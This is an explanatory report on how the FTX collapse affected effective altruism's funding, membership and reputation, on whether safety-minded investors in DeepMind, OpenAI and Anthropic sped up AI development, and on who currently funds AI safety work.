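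Bankman-Fried's pardon application was still pending in September, according to Exame, and President Trump has said publicly that he does not intend to grant a pardon. Even if Trump changes his mind, a pardon may not help Bankman-Fried much. White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he applied for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but would not let him out early.

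In a prison interview for The Economist's *Money Talks* podcast in November, Bankman-Fried still denied committing fraud. According to newmoney, he described FTX as a legitimate and successful business that suffered a run, and said his real failure was being too weak to fight the people who took it over.

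## How did the FTX collapse change effective altruism and AI safety?

The University of Oxford (2022) listed Bankman-Fried's pledge first among significant pledges to Giving What We Can, a charity whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective causes. He had joined in 2016 and pledged most of his fortune, which was worth about $20 billion when the list appeared. Eight months later, the effective altruism movement had lost one of its largest funders, and people outside the movement had started to associate it with fraud.

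### The money

Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but in November 2022 it paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the EA community. It honoured existing commitments and kept making some small or urgent grants. It lifted the pause in January 2023 but kept a higher bar for funding than before the pause. With the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy had more projects to choose from but no extra money to pay for them. Its own resources had also shrunk, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen, so some of the tightening would have happened without the fraud at FTX.

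Open Philanthropy invited FTX grantees who had lost funding to apply if they worked in its own fields, but it did not promise to replace what they had lost. People in the movement disagreed about how generous it should be. Some argued that Open Philanthropy should spend faster for a year or so, because the good people and ideas were all still there and each remaining dollar would do more than usual. Others replied that a Future Fund grant didn't prove a project was worth keeping, and that weaker projects needed about three months of funding to wind down.

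Lightcone Infrastructure closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023, partly to save money and partly because its leaders had begun to doubt whether the community that used them was doing good.

Ordinary donors pulled back too. From its start in 2017 until December 2022, EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier. People give most in December, and in the previous five years EA Funds had averaged 36 per cent more donors in December than in November. In 2022 the increase was only 6 per cent. By September 2023, EA Funds had about 20 per cent fewer donors than a year earlier. Donations in the first nine months of 2023 were 23 per cent lower than in the same period of 2022, although a weak technology sector probably explains part of the drop.

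AI safety lost less existing funding than Bankman-Fried's fortune would suggest, since the Future Fund's AI grants had come to only a small fraction of Open Philanthropy's spending on the field. It lost more in expected funding. Researchers had planned around a donor who talked of giving far more, and some had left jobs because of it.

### What members thought, and what they did

Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs the movement's regular survey, added questions about FTX in December 2022. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people, most of whom were already taking the main survey and agreed to answer the extra questions. Their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November.

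People disagreed about whether half a point was a lot. In June 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism summarised the available surveys in a forum post, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, and concluded that the crash had not changed sentiment much overall. A reader objected that anyone who would rate a community 3 out of 10 has probably left it, so scores on this kind of question nearly always fall between about 7 and 9.5, and half a point is a good part of that range. Figures posted in the same discussion support the objection. Among 951 people who gave a rating for both dates, 43 per cent had become less satisfied and only 4 per cent more satisfied.

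In answer to other questions, about 31 per cent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, 58 per cent had new concerns about its central organisations, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles. Rethink Priorities found that people who gave high priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less worried on every question. This is a little surprising, since Bankman-Fried's biggest fund had been set up for those causes.

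A year later, 398 people answered a follow-up survey. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in the weeks after the collapse. Over the previous year, 39 per cent had become less involved and 29 per cent more involved. Forty-one per cent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13 per cent gave FTX as a very important reason, fewer than the 22 per cent who named the movement's choice of causes.

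Satisfaction looks much healthier in the 2024 EA Survey, averaging 7.11 compared with 7.26 in 2020. But only 2,078 people took part, down from 3,567 in 2022. Turnout depends on how much the organisers advertise, so the roughly 1,500 fewer respondents did not necessarily all leave the movement. Still, if unhappy people left and stopped responding, that alone could raise the average.

People's behavior is harder to explain away than their survey answers. The effective altruism newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to the start of November 2022, then lost about 153 a month over the nine months from December. Visits to the movement's introductory web page fell to their lowest level since 2017, but that decline may have begun in early 2022, before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought a burst of new visitors in the autumn. 80,000 Hours, which gives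 career advice and emphasizes AI, saw no big fall in its figures.

New members of Giving What We Can give the longest run of comparable numbers.

| Year | New 10% pledges |
|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 1,400 |
| 2023 | About 600 |
| 2024 | About 900 |
| 2025 | 1,080 |
| 2026 (target) | About 1,500 |

Max Klijnstra of Giving What We Can supplied the exact count for 2025, and the target comes from the charity's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026). Even if the charity meets the target, returning to the 2022 level will have taken four years. The comparison is slightly unfair because 2022 was exceptional, with a bestselling book and much publicity, some of it about Bankman-Fried.

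The total number of pledges still rose throughout, and Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) announced the 10,000th. But a pledge doesn't guarantee donations, and the charity can directly see those of about 30 per cent of its pledgers. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than the charity had thought. Bankman-Fried's own pledge was the extreme case of giving less than promised.

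The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* also reports a recovery. Engagement with the centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, above the target of 7.5 to 10 per cent, after two years of moderate decline.

| People counted once a year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended an EA Summit | 409 | 1,095 |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 |
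| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 |

The recovery is real but narrower than the headline figures suggest. Attendance more than doubled in 2025, as would be expected when the Centre ran nine EA Summits instead of three. Use of the Forum, which doesn't depend on the number of events, barely changed. But the Centre's spending rose by only 0.4 per cent on a like-for-like basis, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the extra attendance.

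### Did the public notice?

The FTX collapse mostly did not change the public's view of effective altruism (EA), because hardly anyone had heard of it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults and weighted the results to match the population. About 12 per cent said they had heard of EA, but 8 per cent also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain what EA meant, the researchers estimated that 1 to 2 per cent had really heard of it. Their first survey of this kind, of 4,890 adults in mid-2024, gave much the same result. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* also reports no dramatic rise in awareness in earlier polling, from May 2022 to October 2023.

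Of the few Americans who know what EA is, 65 to 70 per cent view it favourably and 20 to 28 per cent unfavourably. Those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. FTX may have caused the difference, but people who follow business scandals may differ in other ways too. The comparison also rests on only about 55 to 110 people, or 1 to 2 per cent of the sample of 5,600.

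Similarly, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that in campus interviews between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of the 233 students who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or its founder. But the interviewers asked where students had heard of EA and what they thought it was, so students could answer without mentioning that FTX had put them off.

The surveys are reassuring about the general public, but a movement this small depends more on the good opinion of a few thousand people in AI laboratories, universities, governments and newspapers. Those people are also the most likely to have read about the fraud. When a reader asked in June 2023 whether anyone planned to survey groups like machine learning researchers, the post's author knew of no such plan.

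### The warnings

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, gave a specific reason for the loss of trust in leaders. It traced the story back to the early months of Alameda, which had been an effective altruist project from the start. Jaan Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million in cryptocurrency, and Luke Ding, another EA donor, invested $6 million. Almost all the early staff came from the movement, and Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism.

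Within months, several of them wanted him to leave. Naia Bouscal, then an engineer at Alameda, told the magazine that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. In April 2018 four executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign and offered to buy him out. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence" and misreporting numbers, and said he would lie for his own gain. He refused to resign, and the executives left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

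Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky around that time, according to four people who knew of the conversations. At least three people separately warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Bouscal recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". In an email that TIME saw, a senior figure complained that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the Centre did not respond when TIME asked why.

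MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. All of them have a decent defence. Nobody who raised the alarm alleged a specific crime or foresaw anything on the scale of FTX, which didn't yet exist. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of older quarrels at the Centre. West, who had quit Alameda in the same walkout, wrote in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023) that he had considered the firm a failure at that point. A row at a failing start-up seemed less important in 2018 than it does now. Professional investors in FTX also missed the fraud.

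But those investors had not spoken to the people who walked out. The warnings were too vague to predict a fraud, but they were reason enough not to vouch for Bankman-Fried. They concerned honesty, bookkeeping and the mixing of separate funds, and FTX failed on all of these. In 2022 MacAskill described himself on a podcast as "remarkably aligned with Sam" and recommended him to Musk without reservation. By then the Future Fund was giving about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. A former colleague of his told the magazine, "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance." This is one anonymous person's opinion, but a movement that depends on a few donors will always have a financial reason not to believe bad things about them.

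A cryptocurrency donor had already embarrassed effective altruism before FTX collapsed. Ben Delo, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, had made donations and a large pledge before US prosecutors charged him in 2020 over the exchange's weak controls on money laundering. He later pleaded guilty. Kahn reported that Kerry Vaughan, a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee who had broken with the movement, claimed MacAskill then stopped mentioning Delo as an important donor but kept promoting Bankman-Fried.

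### Investigations that answered a narrower question

Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent group, hired the law firm Mintz to look into its dealings with FTX. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent 11 years in the same federal prosecutor's office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reported in December 2023 that the lawyers had found no evidence that the charity's staff or leaders knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed the next day that the charity had described his findings accurately.

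Critics wanted to know what effective altruism's leaders had made of the warnings about Bankman-Fried, and why they had kept praising him. Hardly anyone had seriously suggested that the leaders knew about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report of its investigation. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from its board in 2023 over how it and other leaders had handled FTX, asked for an external investigation into the movement's mistakes, with public results. *We need an independent investigation* repeated her call and noted that others had made it too, but nobody has carried out such an investigation.

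There is a case for that reluctance. A public report would have given material to anyone who wanted to sue while the FTX estate was still recovering money from charities, and the people involved could have refused to talk. The case for silence was strong in 2023 but became weaker after Effective Ventures settled with the estate that December.

The UK's charity regulator opened its own inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures on 19 December 2022. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry*. After the collapse, the other trustees kept both men out of decisions about FTX. The regulator closed the case in May 2024 and found no improper conduct by the trustees, though it had worried about how their connections looked, as Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation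 into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports. It concluded that they had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX failed, a finding the charity welcomed in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*.

That clears the trustees of Effective Ventures of mismanaging its funds in the crisis. The Charity Commission set out to examine whether the charity had protected itself from financial and reputational damage, not to judge whom the trustees should have trusted in 2018.

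The largest structural change was the break-up of Effective Ventures. Its British and American charities had housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and others, so a legal claim over one project could threaten others in the same charity. Effective Ventures decided to turn the projects into independent organisations, which it expected to make the movement more resilient. By early 2026 only the Centre for Effective Altruism remained, and it hoped to leave by the middle of the year. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that it had absorbed EA Funds and grown from 42 staff to 66. Legal risk is more spread out than in 2022, but a good deal of the movement's activity now runs through the Centre.

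Effective Ventures also tightened its policies on conflicts of interest and its checks on donors. More ambitious proposals were not adopted. Some members wanted elected leaders or a community vote on how to spend large grant budgets, and Kagan wanted someone to establish who, if anyone, leads the movement and what they are responsible for. In the follow-up survey, 46 per cent of respondents wanted more change than had happened, and 26 per cent did not. In 2024, almost two years after the collapse, Effective Ventures posted reflections by Zachary Robinson, who had run half of the organisation before moving to the Centre. He acknowledged that some people felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by leaders.

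### Did the ideas encourage the fraud?

Dustin Moskovitz wrote in November 2022 that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him convenient excuses, and that "Either is bad." He was by then the movement's most important remaining donor.

The best evidence for the accusation was Caroline Ellison's testimony at the trial. She said that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions purely by how much good they do overall, and that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that. She also recalled him saying he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

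The coin toss comes from an argument about risk that effective altruists had taken seriously for years. A second million dollars improves a person's life much less than the first, so betting everything on a coin toss would be foolish. But a second million given to fight a vast problem may do nearly as much good as the first, so a donor should accept more risk than a selfish investor would. If the good done rises in proportion to the money, the donor should care only about expected value.

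In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of wiping it out, played again and again. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 times the starting value, but the player has only a one in 840 chance of having 1,024 times as much, and otherwise has nothing. Cowen pointed out that continuing to play leads to ruin. Bankman-Fried answered that it might also lead to an enormously valuable existence.

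Most people would take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The argument also fits Bankman-Fried's own situation badly. He was one of the largest donors to a small field, and the Future Fund was already having trouble finding new organisations to fund, so his tenth billion would have done far less good than his first. The argument is also about a donor's own money, so it doesn't justify risking money that belonged to FTX's customers.

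MacAskill defended the movement by arguing that Bankman-Fried had broken rules it already had. He wrote in November 2022 that anyone who committed such a fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of effective altruism, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. Kahn notes that MacAskill quoted earlier passages making the same point, from his own writing and that of Toby Ord, another founder of the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism already listed integrity among its guiding principles, and Karnofsky had warned before the collapse that effective altruism works best with plenty of moderation.

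MacAskill and Ord argued against harmful means partly on the grounds that the scandal would eventually do the cause more harm than the money did good. This accurately predicted what happened with FTX, but it is a weak reason for honesty because it depends on a forecast, and a man who is sure he won't get caught will make a different forecast. A rule against stealing works better if people don't recalculate whenever they feel confident, and if they treat customers' rights as a reason in themselves. Many effective altruists believe this. Ellison's account suggests that Bankman-Fried had heard the utilitarian arguments for such rules and rejected them.

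Philosophy may also have had little to do with the fraud. By June 2022 Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and Bankman-Fried could either let the firm fail or use customers' deposits and hope for better prices. Many owners of failing businesses have made the second choice without reading any moral philosophy, because they would lose everything if they stopped and might keep it if they went on. Many cryptocurrency frauds had no connection with effective altruism. The people who tried to remove him in 2018 were also effective altruists, so the same ideas had not kept them from noticing sloppy accounts and broken promises.

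On balance, effective altruism's stated norms were clear enough that Bankman-Fried breached them, and the movement did not tell him to steal. It still shares the blame, because it brought him recruits, early capital and respectability, it treated his appetite for risk as admirable, and its leaders discounted the people who knew him best. MacAskill partly conceded this at the time: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." A published principle restrains people only if someone is prepared to turn down money because of it, as the trustees of Our World in Data had done.

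### Dropping the name

In the follow-up survey, 31 per cent of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects and ideas. Many organisations did the same, especially in AI safety. Only 6 per cent of respondents had permanently stopped promoting EA projects and ideas.

The Centre for Effective Altruism planned to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025 but ended the year with three, partly because effective altruism's damaged reputation made candidates nervous. One applicant admitted having avoided any job that would put EA on a CV. AI policy groups have to talk to officials of every party, and their association with the movement gave opponents an easy line of attack. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, linking concern about AI risk to Bankman-Fried's money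 as late as November 2025. The failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 further hurt the movement's reputation, since press coverage blamed it partly on directors with ties to the movement.

Avoiding the effective altruism name creates a collective action problem, as the Centre for Effective Altruism recognises. Each group benefits from the movement's donors and recruits whether or not it uses the name, but avoids some trouble by not using it. If the successful groups all drop the name, it will be associated mostly with the scandals. The Centre thinks the trend has begun to reverse. In 2025 one of its staff published an April Fools' post making fun of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent", and it became one of the most popular posts in the EA Forum's history.

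Another, innocent explanation is that a growing share of people in AI safety were never effective altruists. But a group that drops the label while keeping the same funders and mostly the same staff risks looking as if it was hiding the connection if a journalist or senator discovers it.

### ChatGPT arrived 19 days later

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. This makes it almost impossible to measure the collapse's effect on AI safety by comparing the field before and after. Most measures tied to the EA name fell or levelled off in 2023, although attendance at EA's London conference rose. AI safety had its busiest year. The pause letter drew tens of thousands of signatures in the spring, and Britain hosted an international AI safety summit in November. The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes around the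 time of the summit.

The AI boom seems to have caused most of that growth. Governments acted because the technology had suddenly become impressive and popular, and they didn't need Bankman-Fried's money to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said that recent progress had changed his mind about how soon they might arrive. Public attention also shifted towards AI. Rethink Priorities found that 62 per cent of American adults had heard of OpenAI in early 2025, up 7 percentage points in about half a year, while recognition of FTX had slipped to 16 per cent.

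The movement still deserves some of the credit. Its donors had spent a decade paying for courses, fellowships and research groups, so when ChatGPT prompted governments and companies to look for people who had thought about AI catastrophes, many of the available candidates had come through EA programmes. Even Giving What We Can, which exists to promote donations, is now trying to copy the success of *AI in Context*, a video series about AI from 80,000 Hours.

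The collapse may still have harmed AI safety, which might have grown faster with the money and without the embarrassment. Work on pandemics would be a useful comparison, because it lost the same donor, had received more of his money than AI had, and had no event like the release of ChatGPT to revive it.

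## Did money given out of fear of AI speed up its development?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies behind the AI boom, took early money from people who feared the technology. Critics inside the AI safety community say these backers helped start the race they were afraid of. The backers mostly answer that the race was coming anyway and that it was better to have some worried people involved.

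### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer from London with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that he really wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, took him to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

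Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Business Insider reports that this persuaded Thiel to meet the founders the next day.

Thiel put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. According to company-register figures in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, his Founders Fund held 27 per cent of the shares, more than Hassabis did, when Google bought the company for about $600 million in January 2014. If all shares sold at the same price, that stake was worth roughly $160 million. Tallinn's fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on the technology.

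Thiel's money mattered most at the start, but he did not invest out of fear. Hodson recounts that at the 2009 summit, Thiel said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the expected explosion of machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive. People who did fear AI provided the conference, the introduction and some of the later funding.

### A board seat for $30 million

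Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a better example of money given out of fear of AI, because it came from a programme on the risks of advanced AI and brought no financial return. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

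OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger arrangement. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy said the main benefit would come from the partnership, not the money. It thought if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and push for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It was right to disclose these ties, but a funder this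 close to a company will find it hard to conclude that the company is making things worse.

The $30 million grant was large for OpenAI in 2017. Judging by OpenAI's later figures, and assuming they include the grant, it made up a bit over a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised. Defenders of the grant point out that OpenAI already existed and had other rich backers. They argue that without the money, OpenAI would have run short of cash earlier and set up its for-profit company before 2019, so the grant may even have delayed its move into commerce.

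Critics reply that this kind of research is a gamble, and more money buys more attempts. With less money, OpenAI might have had less to show Microsoft when it was looking for investors. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the grant. Microsoft eventually invested more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave, so the grant is unlikely to have sped up AI development by years, though a few months is possible.

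Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors had the legal power to fire him, but he was back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

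### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. On 28 May 2021 their new company, Anthropic, announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others joined (Anthropic, 2021). The company said the money would pay for research on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei also said the goal was to make systems "more capable", so anyone who read the announcement could see that the money would pay for more than safety research. FTX's much larger investment came later.

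Tallinn gave his reasons in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that an investor who worried about extinction would replace one who only wanted profits. He liked having a company focused on safety, but even then he told himself that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could speed everyone up.

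Moskovitz did not explain in the announcement why he invested. Tallinn has described his own policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and says that Moskovitz's is similar. The policy is a hedge, because AI shares rise if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. If AI advances slowly, the shares do poorly but the need is less urgent. The hedge only makes sense if the investment itself does little to speed up AI.

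Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, shared Tallinn's fears but turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning a stake would bias him in its favour.

### Why critics think it sped things up

DeepMind is the best example of a company that received money few others would have offered at the time. In 2010, most investors had no interest in a London company that had no product and wanted to build a machine as clever as a person. Thiel was comfortable with the idea partly because it was so unfashionable, as a second *Book review* of Mallaby's history explains.

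Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on a single team, but more companies followed, each started partly because its founders distrusted the others. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, the Amodeis started Anthropic because they had lost confidence in OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI because he distrusted all of them.

Tallinn said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in April 2026 that Hassabis had meant for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make the technology safer. He said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas move between the companies so easily that none of them gets far ahead, and a company that slows down by itself drops out of the race.

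The launch of ChatGPT shows how a cautious company can speed up a race even while delaying its own product. According to Semafor, Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back over safety concerns. In the *Book review*'s account of Mallaby, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch, and rushed ChatGPT out. OpenAI would surely have released a chatbot eventually, so the rumour may have brought the launch forward by only weeks or months. But Anthropic's caution gained very little time, because its existence as a competitor was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

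Critics also blame the research. Anthropic's founding team had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3 and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Both encouraged other companies to build bigger models. Some of the team had also worked on training AI with human feedback, which began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to appeal to the public. Tallinn admits that much of the safety community's technical work has helped make AI more capable.

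Finally, Tallinn told Manifold that worrying about AI helps with recruitment, because capable researchers know AI could get out of hand and are more willing to follow a leader who admits it. He thinks this may be one reason Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had to pay so much to attract talent. If he is right, the safety movement helped AI companies hire researchers whom money alone would not easily have attracted.

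### What the investors answer

The usual reply is that Google would have built these systems anyway. It had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers. In 2017 its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind lost £282 million that year, about 140 times what it had raised in its first round. The donors' early contributions look tiny by comparison.

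But Google was slow to use what it had. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated the value of simply making models bigger and fell behind for a while, as the *Book review* notes. Google treated chatbots as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. Without OpenAI, Google would very probably have built similar systems, but quite possibly a few years later.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued that if everyone worried about AI left the field, progress would slow only slightly because others would fill the gap. His wife's stake in the company is a reason for caution, but a version of the argument doesn't depend on trusting him. If worried people refuse to work on advanced AI, the people who worry least will build it. That might not be worth a delay of a few months but would be worth a delay of ten years, so the disagreement is about how much time a boycott would gain.

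The investors can also point to changes in how companies behave. According to one of Hodson's sources, DeepMind's founders got Google to sign an agreement that would put any human-level AI they built under an ethics board that included all three founders. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Mythos, and Tallinn called that decision the first serious sign that a company might restrain itself.

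These are real changes, but the companies can mostly undo them. DeepMind's board kept its membership secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promises to pause.

Investors have had less influence than they hoped. Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser got the seat but has since left. When the institute published its pause letter in 2023, Anthropic didn't sign, saying it never signs petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor soon afterwards. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than its rivals, but said he was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems.

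By 2026 he had even less say. Anthropic's board had grown and decisions came faster, and he told Manifold that he had no direct part in the decision to delay Mythos. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

The investors' claim that their money did little to speed Anthropic up also conflicts with their claim that it gave them influence over the company. Tallinn says that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and chose investors like him because they did not want pressure for quick profits. That is believable, since the founders had helped to build GPT-3 and Google invested $300 million in the company within two years, so his money probably did little to speed Anthropic up. But a company that can easily replace an investor has little reason to obey him. That leaves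 the profit that Tallinn and Moskovitz can give away as the main argument for the investment.

Tallinn seems to accept much of this. He has said it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest, but he also says that people in AI safety can be much more certain that they are having an effect than that the effect is good.

### If Thiel had turned DeepMind down

Of these cases, DeepMind had the scarcest early money, so it is a fair place to test with numbers whether such money sped up AI development. Other investors supplied £600,000 of the first £2 million, so there were willing backers besides Thiel, though they offered much less. If he had said no in 2010, the founders might have started smaller. Hassabis had once run a games studio, and he later sketched a plan for games to pay for the research.

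Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have found another backer fairly soon. The *Book review* reports that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Within another year or so, Google, Facebook and Musk had all tried to buy it, and Facebook offered more than Google. One or two years is therefore a sensible guess for the delay. That guess could be too short, because those buyers wanted a company with results and a team, and without Thiel DeepMind might have had neither. But neural networks also made a famous leap in image recognition in 2012, which had nothing to do with him.

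A delay at DeepMind would not have delayed the whole field of AI by the same amount. The overall effect depends on how much it would have slowed other companies, which is also a guess.

| Share of the delay that reaches the whole field (guess) | DeepMind one year late (guess) | DeepMind two years late (guess) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 month | About 2 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

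The low figure makes sense if language models are what matter, since DeepMind invented neither the transformer nor GPT. The high figure makes sense because Musk and Altman might have started OpenAI later, or not at all, if there had been no DeepMind for Google to buy in 2014. ChatGPT could then have come much later too.

A middle figure of 25 per cent seems about right. There is also perhaps a one in two chance that another investor would have stepped in quickly enough to prevent any real delay. Halving the middle row to account for this gives an expected delay of six weeks to three months for the whole field. The estimate could rise to a year or more if OpenAI depended entirely on DeepMind, or fall to almost nothing if Google would have done it all anyway.

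Even this estimate measures the effect of money from Thiel, who hoped AI would develop faster. The people who feared AI are to blame only if Hassabis would not have reached Thiel without their conference. Hassabis had planned the meeting for a year and seems unlikely to have given up.

Thiel may also have sped up DeepMind's work by refusing to fund it. The *Book review* says money worries drove the sale to Google, though Hodson says the company still had plenty of cash. If the review is right, Thiel's withdrawal in 2012 helped lead DeepMind to an owner with far more computing power than he could have provided. Refusing to fund an AI company does not necessarily slow it down, because the company may find a richer backer.

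If the whole field had been a year or two behind, ChatGPT would have appeared in late 2023 or 2024. Safety researchers, of whom there were still very few in 2022, would have had more time. But governments would also have started later, without ChatGPT to prompt them. Chips would have kept improving, so the first chatbot might have been more powerful and the next ones might have followed faster. People should be suspicious of this last argument, because AI companies like it and it can justify almost any amount of hurry. Even so, a year's delay would probably have given the world somewhat less than a year of extra preparation.

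## Who pays for AI safety work now?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving, pay for more AI safety work than all the other large grantmakers combined. Jaan Tallinn and a few foundations provide most of the rest. Two new sources, the OpenAI Foundation and people who own Anthropic shares, could eventually overtake all of them.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and kept the name Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It had stayed separate from Good Ventures because it eventually wanted to advise other donors too, and the new name reflects that aim. When it announced the change, it turned its programmes into funds that other rich people can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also draws up lists of possible grants for donors who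 would rather choose for themselves.

So far the other donors supply a minority of the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), they gave more than $100 million through Coefficient in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the more than $1 billion it directed that year across all causes, from malaria to farm animals. Their share of the AI money may well be lower, since the two big funds Coefficient set up with other donors in mind are for lead poisoning and economic growth. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams and once sat on Anthropic's board, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that he expected Good Ventures alone to provide around $1 billion for AI grants that year.

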